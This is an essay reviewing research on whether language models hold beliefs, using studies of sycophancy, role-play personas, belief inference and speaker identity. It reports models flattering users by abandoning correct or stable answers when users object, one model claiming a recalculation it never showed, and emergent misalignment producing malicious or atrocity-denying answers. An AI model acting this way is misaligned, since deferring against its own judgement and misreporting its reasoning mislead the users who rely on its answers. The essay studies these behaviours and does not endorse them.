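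In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In each test conversation, the model had already answered a moral question or an arithmetic problem. The user then objected in one sentence and asked for the answer again. For a matched control, the researchers deleted only the objection, so the difference between the two results measures the objection's effect. They replayed conversations this way about 760,000 times.

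GPT-5 mini changed its moral verdicts 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, how much an opposing opinion affected a model's verdicts was almost unrelated to how much a challenge alone did. Neither had much effect on Claude Opus 5.

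### Four explanations of a changed answer

A changed answer could have at least four explanations, and each suggests a different test.

| Explanation | What happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The model chose its words partly at random and happened to choose differently | Ask again without a challenge and count the changes |
| Deference | The model gave the answer the user seemed to want | Attribute the opposing view to the user in one version and to somebody else in another |
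| Reconsideration | The model worked through the problem again and found an error | Use questions with known answers, and check whether wrong answers change more often than right ones |
| No settled view | The model hardly favoured one answer over the other to begin with | Ask the question many times in fresh conversations, before any challenge |

Laban and colleagues made each model always choose its most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the FlipFlop results. But such a model may still have no settled view. If it gives A a probability of 51% and B 49%, it will answer A every time, until a small change in the conversation makes it answer B every time.

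Huang and Zhang left random sampling on and measured its effect. Suppose a model calls an action acceptable in 80% of fresh conversations and wrong in 20%. If it has just said "wrong" and its next answer is independent of that one, it will switch 80% of the time even if nobody objects. On the moral questions, the models switched far less often than this calculation predicts. An answer already in the conversation seems to make the model more likely to give the same answer again, even if the researchers wrote the first one into the transcript themselves. This resembles standing by a commitment, but a tendency to repeat earlier text would produce the same result.

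To measure how settled each model's answers were, the researchers asked every moral question 21 times in fresh conversations. An opposing opinion from the user had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where a model's answers were divided than on those where all 21 agreed. Much of the apparent deference therefore occurs where the model had no firm answer. But Claude Sonnet 5 answered all 21 times that it was acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, then called this wrong when the user said so fairly confidently. Across all the questions where its 21 answers agreed, the user's opinion made it change its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often.

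The arithmetic problems help to separate deference from reconsideration because they have right answers. After most of the objections, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and about nine in ten of those replies reached the right answer. Sonnet gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In one conversation, it announced a recalculation but showed none, and gave a new wrong value.

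Sonnet was less likely to correct a wrong answer after a bare challenge when the transcript included a flawed calculation supporting that answer than when it contained only the wrong value.

Deference is also hard to distinguish from reasonable trust. A person may sensibly become less confident when a friend disagrees, even if the friend gives no reasons. *BASIL* (2025) proposes comparing how far a model's stated probabilities move when the user holds a view with how far they move when a third person holds it. If the model has no evidence that the user is better informed, any extra movement towards the user's view is probably deference. The method also checks whether the user's opinion moves the model's probabilities further from what the laws of probability require.

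A user who objects often also supplies a different answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the two separately on smaller open models. Telling a model only that it was wrong rarely led it to the right answer. Supplying the right answer often did, but supplying a plausible wrong one made the models give up many right answers. On 81 questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong answer and was still wrong when asked again. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of these errors, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected between 75% and 95% of them, depending on the phrasing. The errors were stable until somebody proposed an alternative, which makes it hard to say whether the model had false beliefs or none.

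### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Whether a chatbot that changes its answer when challenged has beliefs depends on what a belief is. Interpretationism ties beliefs to the explanation of behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a more exact version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

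Daniel Dennett's account of belief starts from a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. An interpreter treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People do this when they expect a chess computer to protect its queen. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, even if it has no separate internal part for each belief.

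David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Like Davidson's interpreter, Lewis's applies a principle of charity. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Lewis's interpreter can also use facts about Karl's brain, whereas Davidson's has to rely on behaviour alone. Chalmers places Dennett in the same behavioural tradition as Davidson.

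Suppose a chatbot answers A in every fresh conversation but switches to B whenever a user objects. Dennett's interpreter could say that it believes A and wants to please the user, or that it believes whatever the user last told it. She should choose the account that predicts more, which is the first if the chatbot says B but still relies on A when it writes a computer program for the same user, and the second if it relies on B in everything it does afterwards. When the two accounts predict equally well, Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which is correct. Lewis's interpreter could also examine the computation. If the internal activity that normally accompanies A continues while the chatbot writes B, she has a reason to say it still believes A.

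Neither version requires a believer to be perfectly consistent. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis wrote that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions. A chatbot whose answer depends on how a question is worded might have fragmented beliefs too. But a fragment is useful to an interpreter only if it explains more than one answer. If every rewording of a question needs its own fragment, the fragments explain no more than a list of the chatbot's answers would.

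A model whose answers vary at random might call an action acceptable in 60% of conversations without being 60% confident that it is, since a person with that much confidence could sensibly answer "acceptable" every time. Chalmers suggests that such a model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. For example, someone who can recall an old neighbour's name only on some days neither clearly believes nor clearly fails to believe that this was the neighbour's name.

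### Beliefs as internal states

Other philosophers think that predictable behaviour is not enough for belief. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each reply as it is needed. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence. Defenders of Dennett can reply that nobody could build the machine, because there are too many possible conversations. Lewis's interpreter has an easier answer, because she can look inside the machine.

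On Jerry Fodor's view, to believe that it is raining is to have a sentence-like representation of rain in one's head that plays the role of a belief. Seeing rain tends to produce this representation, which leads one to take an umbrella when combined with a wish to stay dry. In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed conditions of this kind for language models. They consider an internal state a good candidate for a belief if it is accurate and coherent, works the same way across subjects, and helps produce what the model does.

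Chalmers's long-term goal is a thought logger, a system that would use another system's internals to list its beliefs, goals and similar attitudes as it runs. His example is a chess program whose log shows the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. If a chatbot gave in to a user and its log showed "Judgement: the answer is A. Goal: agree with the user. Action: say B," that would be good evidence of deference.

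Chalmers thinks that what an internal state represents depends on what information it carries and how the system uses that information. His example is a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers built a probe, a small program that learned to tell from the network's internal activity whether a given square held a black piece. The probe's success showed that the activity carried information about the board. When the researchers changed the activity to correspond to a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece, which showed that it also used the information.

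No existing method produces anything close to a full log. Researchers have to train a separate probe for each statement they want to look for, and they need to know independently when the statement is true. A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it is often inaccurate about why the model gave its answer.

Tran gives an example of a misleading probe. Tran trained it to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model's first answer to a question was right, then kept it fixed for the rest of the conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose when the model switched to a right answer, but also when the model repeated a wrong one. The probe seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer rather than whether the answer was true. On four of the other models, even this pattern did not hold for new questions.

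### Arguments against and for attributing beliefs

These results give a serious reason to doubt that language models have beliefs. Beliefs normally respond to evidence, but Claude Sonnet 5 reversed its answer about cleaning wounds because a user disagreed. Beliefs also connect with one another. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers altered an older model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". Anyone who believed the tower was in Rome could make both connections.

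The usual signs of confidence also disagreed when Tran measured several of them on the same replies from Qwen2.5-7B. As the conversation went on, the model's stated confidence fell, the probability it gave to the words of its answer often rose, and the probability that it would judge its own answer true barely changed. Tran argues that these can't all measure a single underlying confidence.

Sceptics can also explain the behaviour by the model's training, without mentioning beliefs. Saadat and Nemzer argue that when a user asks "Are you sure?", a model has no internal measure of certainty to consult and just continues the conversation. If so, attributing a belief to the model doesn't help explain its behaviour, and may lead people to wrongly expect it to keep its answer.

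Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite view. Like Millière and Buckner, they deny that a model trained to predict text must be only a text predictor. They point out that a banknote can be dyed linen and cotton and still be worth a hundred dollars. Training might explain how a model came to have beliefs, as childhood does for people. They also deny that a model that performs poorly must lack a mind. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and refuse to defend what they say, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

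The evidence about behaviour also supports the view that models have beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by checking its work, and it was more likely to abandon a mistake than a correct answer. Saadat and Nemzer themselves review a finding that large models can to some extent predict which of their answers are right, which would be hard to explain if models had no measure of certainty at all. A person's words, hesitations and bets can also suggest different levels of confidence, like Tran's conflicting measures. The altered model may have failed over the Eiffel Tower only because the researchers changed some of its connections and missed others.

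But if a person gave up every opinion as easily as some models do, we would stop predicting her behaviour from her opinions. So comparing models with people doesn't settle whether models have beliefs unless we also measure how much of a model's behaviour its supposed beliefs explain.

### Inferring beliefs from choices

Smolin and Wilder tried to provide such a measure for nine models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is the werewolf, and judged one player. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher result.

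For every case, the model answered 16 prompts separately. In three, it had to estimate a probability, such as the probability that a patient had kidney disease. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, and 12 of these prompts came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt's instruction was to act if the probability was above a third, the second's was to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and the third's was to decide whether to take a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. These are the same problem for anyone who only wants the best average result. If p is the probability of disease and the bet wins r points, its average gain is rp − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1), or a third when r = 2.

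Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They treated z as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0

The log-odds of a probability is the logarithm of its ratio to the probability of the opposite. The numbers α and β vary between prompts, but a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's answers were mostly unrelated, no value of z would predict them well.

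The researchers fitted the formula to some cases and tested it on others, using a model's probability estimates to predict its decisions and its decisions to predict its estimates. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve them. For the best models, asking directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

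They could also predict the most capable models' decisions for an area or wording they had left out when fitting the formula. This makes it less likely that they had just found a separate pattern for each kind of prompt.

The weaker models often gave incompatible answers. Some needed more confidence to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. Even the incompatible answers could depend on a single hidden number, z. Suppose a model puts the chance of kidney disease at 40% but refuses a bet worth taking at any chance above a third. If it always takes that bet when z is above 0.5 and refuses it when z is below, z still predicts both its estimate and its choice. Incompatible answers may therefore come from one belief that the model converts badly into words and decisions, rather than from two conflicting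 beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. One reason for doubt is that z might only summarise the facts of each case. Older patients are more likely to have kidney disease, so the answers of any program that relied on age would predict one another. Two doctors' answers would also predict one another, although the doctors don't share a mind. An interpretationist can reply that using the same facts in the same way across 16 tasks is a large part of having a belief about a patient. The experiment didn't include objections from a user, so it is unclear whether the inferred beliefs would stay the same if a user asked "Are you sure?"

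Smolin and Wilder also tested whether these beliefs belong to the model or to a single running instance of it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then continued separately from each resulting passage and asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case depended on which passage came before. An estimate made after one passage helped predict decisions made after another, but it generally predicted decisions made after the same passage better.

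This branching experiment partly addresses the worry about the two doctors, since the facts of the case were the same in every branch. It also suggests that instances of a model start with similar beliefs from training and can come to differ as they reason. Two instances may therefore disagree about a patient without either contradicting itself.

### Moore's paradox

If a chatbot says B to please a user while still believing A, it asserts something it doesn't believe. If it admitted this, it would say something like "The answer is B, but I don't believe that it is." This is a case of Moore's paradox, the absurdity of saying "p, but I don't believe p". The absurdity disappears in the third person ("It's raining, but she doesn't believe it") and in the past tense ("It was raining, but I didn't believe it"). It also disappears if the speaker is only reading the words aloud, because she then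 implies nothing about her beliefs.

*Assertion and Belief*, the study of Moore's paradox mentioned earlier, used 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed". The researchers gave each statement three endings: Moore's "but I don't believe that", the harmless "but that's okay", and the contradictory "but it isn't". They told 12 models that a woman called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often and the contradictions least often, with Moore's sentences in between. People rank them in the same order. Rewording Moore's sentences didn't generally make the models accept them more.

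In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet in a classroom and adds that she doesn't believe it. The models were much more likely to accept what she said, especially if they reasoned step by step before answering.

| Robin's words | Change in acceptance with reasoning (points) | Change without reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
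| Harmless sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moore's sentence about something not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The classroom made little difference to the other sentences, so the models were mainly responding to whether Robin was asserting the words or reading them.

The researchers then asked the models what Robin would say in 12 different situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said one of Moore's sentences. In one situation, she has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes that it isn't. Most of the models ruled out her saying "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when given that sentence, they accepted this situation as a possible explanation for it. With reasoning on, the models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out when predicting what Robin would say, depending on the model family. Without it, they accepted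 between 2% and 34%. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning more than 89% of the time, which fits the suggestion that they were recalling a rule.

The models were judging Robin's words, not their own, so the study doesn't show that they have beliefs or that they avoid asserting what they don't believe.

A speaker who says "I was wrong" presents herself as having changed her mind, but an ordinary chatbot may say it without any lasting change. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) gave a very small language model an added program that records its claims and its confidence in each. If a user corrects a recorded claim, the program accepts the correction when the recorded confidence is below 0.75 or when a separate set of documents supports the user. The chatbot can say "I was wrong" only if the program has logged a change, and the scoring then treats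 its new answer as a revision rather than a contradiction. The program accepted 44% of true corrections to recorded claims and 15% of false ones, so the chatbot was sometimes right that its record had changed even though the new entry was false.

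## A language model playing a character, and who is speaking

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether light travels through the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled space. The chatbot answers, correctly, that there is no aether. The user then asks it to play Charles Darwin in 1882 and repeats the question, and "Darwin" replies that light does travel through the aether. One model produced both answers, and they can't both be true.

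The model contradicted itself only if one speaker gave both answers and asserted each as its own view. Someone defending the model could say that it asserted only the first answer and gave the second as an actor speaks a line. Or they could say that the assistant and Darwin are two speakers who disagree. They can't say both, because the first defence requires a single speaker who was pretending to be Darwin, while the second requires two speakers who each meant what they said.

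### Whether the model stands by its lines

Sturgeon, Africa and Black in effect tested the first defence in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play 15 characters. Ten were historical people, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character they collected 120 false claims that the character would have believed, like the one about the aether, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

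They produced the characters by four methods, from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. They described the character in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.
2. They put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life into the conversation, without giving the character's name.
3. They fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further, on 300 answers in the character's voice.
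4. They used Open Character Training, which teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment. This happens when training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects too.

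To test whether a model would stand by a claim when challenged, the researchers wrote the claim into the conversation as if the model had just made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions that the model should answer differently if it believed the claim. For example, a model that believed in the aether might use it to explain how starlight crosses empty space. They also used a probe to measure how strongly the model's internal activity represented each claim as true, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

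| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it | Shift towards "true" on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers | 14% | 35% | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it concerns different falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities.

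The fine-tuned models played their characters convincingly, giving the right identity in 98% of test replies. When challenged, they gave up about six in seven of the characters' false beliefs but defended the true ones 65% of the time. Acting alone doesn't seem to explain this difference. Darwin's instructions described him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so he might well back down before experts, but models that were only imitating people who back down easily should have given up true beliefs about as often as false ones. The models often withdrew a false claim while still talking in character, so what they themselves treat as true seems to have influenced which claims they kept.

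The probe is weaker evidence. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, nearly halfway to "true", but they had scored almost as high before fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly respond to how plausible a statement sounds. The probe's score helped predict whether a model would defend a particular claim, but only weakly.

The first defence therefore works well for ordinary role-play. It is less convincing after Open Character Training, when the models usually stood by their characters' false beliefs and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. But this training changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If new weights make a new model, the model trained to play Darwin and the original assistant are still different speakers.

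### Counting speakers

The second defence needs a way of counting speakers. The table lists the main candidates for the speaker. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares most of them as possible owners of mental states. Each cell gives the number of speakers behind two conflicting statements.

| Candidate for the speaker | One conversation, but the company switches models | One conversation, but a new persona takes over | Two conversations with the same model and persona |
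|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Two | One | One |
| The hardware running it | Depends on the machines | Depends on the machines | Depends on the machines |
| The instance: one model in one conversation | Two | One | Two |
| The thread: one conversation, whatever models produce it | One | One | Two |
| The character that emerges in a conversation | One | Probably two | Probably two |
| The persona within one instance | Two | Two | Two |
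| The persona across all of a model's instances | Two | Two | One |
| Nobody | None | None | None |

David Chalmers argued for the thread in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He wanted a candidate that really processes what the user types, lasts through the conversation, forms a single system, and has fairly coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. He eliminated the others roughly as follows:

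1. A model is an abstract mathematical function. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones.
2. A particular piece of hardware may handle only part of a conversation. A company can process one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once.
3. An instance isn't tied to any particular hardware, but it ends if the company switches models. Users can go on talking after a switch as if nothing had happened.
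4. What continues is the conversation. Each stage receives the text so far from the stage before, roughly as a person's present self receives memories from her past self. A thread is a series of stages connected in this way.

Chalmers compared the situation with *Severance*, a television series in which employees' work selves and home selves share a body but not their memories. He is inclined to think that someone remains the same person over time because of memory and psychology, not the body. On his view, two users who get opposite answers about the aether have talked to two speakers, and neither has contradicted itself. If one user gets both answers in a single conversation, without a retraction or a change of role, the thread has contradicted itself even if a different model produced each answer.

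Beckmann and Butlin think a thread leaves too much out. As a model reads and writes, it stores the results of its processing and uses them later, so more than the visible text carries over from one word to the next. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. Claude's internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If a company switched models after "His hunger", the new model would have to reread the text and make its own plan. It might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models brings a new mind.

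They may be right about minds, but the second model can still take on the first one's commitments. It can read everything the first one told the user, and the user can fairly expect it to stand by those statements or correct them. It therefore seems better to attribute beliefs to an instance and commitments to a thread. The philosopher Jonathan Birch accepts neither. He thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because a text record isn't enough to connect separate steps of processing. If he is right, no speaker on the model's side of the conversation lasts long enough to contradict itself.

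### Quasi-beliefs and their critics

Chalmers didn't want his argument to depend on whether language models really have beliefs, so he says that a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. Interpretationism uses the same condition to explain real belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new word. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". By this definition, even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

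Congdon objects that a notion this easy to satisfy leaves out what makes language models interesting, since it also applies to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. He also argues that a single instruction to play a villain inverts a model's quasi-beliefs. In his view, a state that changes so easily is only a prediction about what fits the context.

Chalmers can accept the first point, because he introduced the term to postpone the question of real belief. Sturgeon and colleagues' results partly answer the second. A model playing Darwin says that the aether exists but usually withdraws this when challenged, so it may still quasi-believe that there is no aether. The models with emergent misalignment fit Congdon's description better, but their quasi-beliefs changed through training rather than a single instruction.

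Congdon has another objection to threads. In principle, a company could alternate between two models at every word, and he expects the reply would still be coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist only at the level of single words. But the case could equally support Chalmers, who never required a speaker to use only one model.

### Characters as real patterns

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the speaker is a character that emerges between the user and one or more models. They use Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a pattern that lets people describe or predict something much more efficiently than by listing every physical detail. If attributing beliefs and desires to a character is the best way to predict a conversation, they think it plausible that the character really has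 them.

They test this idea on a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard who follows her around. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desires, but he can also predict it from Roberta's wish to play the queen well. Roberta's wish also predicts what happens when the players stop to argue about the rules. The queen and the bard are therefore not separate minds, and the game contains two minds rather than four.

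Keeling and Street think chatbots are different because no mind like Roberta's stands behind the character. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and outside conversations a model's output is often hard to explain psychologically. But the character is more than something the user imagines, unlike Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. It answers back, so two people can make predictions about it and check them against its replies. It can also survive a change of model, as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives when one man hands the role to another.

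This account fits the ordinary assistant better than it fits the Darwin character. To predict that the character will give up the aether but keep natural selection, we need to know what the model treats as true, not just what Darwin believed. By Keeling and Street's own standard, the character therefore looks like the queen. They could reply that the assistant is a character with a mind and that it plays Darwin, as Roberta plays the queen. In that case the assistant is the only speaker, and the first defence covers its remark about the aether.

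### Personas inside the model

Beckmann and Butlin reach a similar conclusion from evidence about models' internal activity. Researchers have found persona vectors, patterns in this activity that correspond to character traits. Strengthening the "evil" pattern makes a model malicious on almost any subject, and weakening it has the opposite effect. In another study, researchers had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. In each model, a few dimensions accounted for most of the variation in activity among the roles, and the main one separated the helpful assistant from stranger characters.

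Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for a stable character that a model tends to settle into and is hard to dislodge from. They count the assistant and the evil persona as personas, and perhaps "Aura", Chalmers's name for the conscious being that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot. Darwin is only a role that the assistant can play, so the assistant remains the speaker.

They also tested how a persona carries over from one reply to the next. In a conversation where the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into the Aura persona, they shifted the activity stored from its earlier replies towards the assistant, without changing any of the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. They describe this result as preliminary, and the evidence that personas have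 clear boundaries as still incomplete.

If personas are speakers, one way to count them is to treat each persona within an instance as a separate speaker. On this count, if Aura denies what the assistant said earlier in the same conversation, two speakers disagree. One objection is that Aura can still draw on everything the assistant said and stored. Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head, also kept his memories, and most people think he remained one person.

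On the second way of counting, a persona is a single speaker in every conversation where the same model adopts it. Beckmann and Butlin recognize that this makes contradictions easy to produce. If two users gave Aura conflicting accounts of a recent event, Aura would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

The comparison with a person at different times is imperfect, because a person who changes her mind can remember and withdraw what she said before. Without shared memory, Aura in one conversation doesn't know what it asserted in another, so it can't withdraw the assertion or notice if it contradicts it. The branching experiment described earlier, in which instances of one model started with similar beliefs and diverged as they reasoned, suggests a compromise in which the model would be responsible for what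 its instances bring from training, and each instance for what it concludes later.

### Make-believe

*Fictionalism*, in this debate, is the view that a chatbot's persona is a fictional character. *Fictionalism about Personas* contrasts it with realism, the view that the model really has the persona's mental states, and with simulationism, the view that the model simulates the persona. The paper argues that realists can't explain how training would produce those mental states, and that fictionalists can explain the same behaviour without them. If fictionalism is right, a user who talks to the assistant is taking part in make-believe, whether or not she thinks of it that way.

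Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in the leg in another. Watson's accounts conflict within the fiction. Conan Doyle made a slip, but he didn't contradict himself, because he never asserted that anyone had been wounded. On a fictionalist view, a chatbot that says both that the aether exists and that it doesn't has made the same kind of slip. On this view, no real speaker asserted either statement, though both may belong to one character in the story.

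However, people ask chatbots for medical advice, which they don't usually ask of a fictional character like Watson. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that an exchange with a chatbot can be a real conversation, without crediting the model with human-like understanding. If a user points out a conflict and the chatbot revises its answer, both the objection and the revision are real. But the paper separates whether a conversation is real from who its participants are. A fictionalist can therefore accept that the user really objected and still hold that she was objecting to a character.

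### An agent that stopped being Paul

When an AI agent called Paul greeted its user in February 2026, it referred to Paul as someone else and said that it couldn't message the user on Discord, the service it was using to reply. Paul was a persona given to Claude Opus 4.5, which ran continuously and received automatic messages telling it to check for tasks. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated why the persona had disappeared.

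He first suspected that the repeated automatic messages had displaced it, but nothing went wrong in 46 tests with Paul's instructions present throughout. The cause was in the software around the model, which supplied Paul's instructions when a session began but left them out on later turns, although the conversation remained in the context.

Fraile Navarro then compared sessions with and without the instructions. After 1 to 15 automatic messages, he counted a session as a failure if the agent treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that it was on Discord, or sent the user a code meant for the software. None of the 20 sessions with the instructions failed, but 37 of the 40 without them did, and a single automatic message was enough to produce a failure. In another 20 sessions without the instructions, a rich conversation with a person came first instead of automatic messages, and the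 agent kept speaking as Paul in all of them. Restoring the instructions within a conversation made the agent speak as Paul again in all 5 tests.

Telling the agent that the user was reading its messages on Discord restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions, and even those recoveries were mostly superficial. He asked agents that seemed to have recovered, and agents that had kept their instructions, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of the 18 recovered agents identified itself primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 of the others. He changed to this scoring method after the people and models judging the replies disagreed, but his original method gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. All the tests used one model and one kind of software, so other agents may behave differently.

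Suppose the agent said "I'm Paul" on Monday and "I'm Claude, not Paul" on Tuesday, in one continuing conversation. If the instance or the thread is the speaker, it gave two conflicting accounts of itself. If Paul and Claude are separate speakers, both statements could be true. But Paul may be only a role, in which case Claude was speaking all along. Among the agents that had kept their instructions, every one that identified itself as Paul also mentioned the underlying model, which partly supports this last reading.

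Users can't settle this from the conversation alone. In one set of tests, Fraile Navarro greeted agents without calling them Paul, and none showed an obvious change of identity. When he asked them directly, all ten said they were Claude. Someone who accuses Paul of breaking a promise may be talking to an agent that no longer answers as Paul, though on the thread view the promise still binds it.

### An actor, a press secretary and a ghostwriter

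An actor who says in a play that the aether exists isn't asserting it, and a chatbot playing Darwin at a user's request isn't asserting what it says as Darwin. But an actor can leave the stage and say what she thinks. When a chatbot stops playing Darwin, it normally goes back to being the assistant, which is itself a character, produced by training. The audience at a play also knows it is watching a play, whereas someone who asks the assistant a factual question usually wants a true answer.

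A press secretary speaks for someone else. When Ron Ziegler announced that Nixon's earlier statements were inoperative, it didn't matter whether Ziegler had believed them, because they were the White House's statements. A company's chatbot is similar when it describes the company's own policies, so two instances that describe a policy in conflicting ways can make the company contradict itself. On most other questions, the chatbot doesn't speak for the company. Meta, for example, has no official position on the aether for Llama to report, though Meta may be responsible for harm that Llama's mistakes cause.

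A ghostwriter can write one politician's speech for a tax and another's speech against it without contradicting herself, because each politician adopts the words by delivering them. The same is true of a chatbot that drafts both speeches. But when a user asks whether the aether exists, nobody will deliver the answer as a speech. The user reads it to find out what is true, so if the chatbot later gives her the opposite answer, she hasn't contradicted herself by receiving both.
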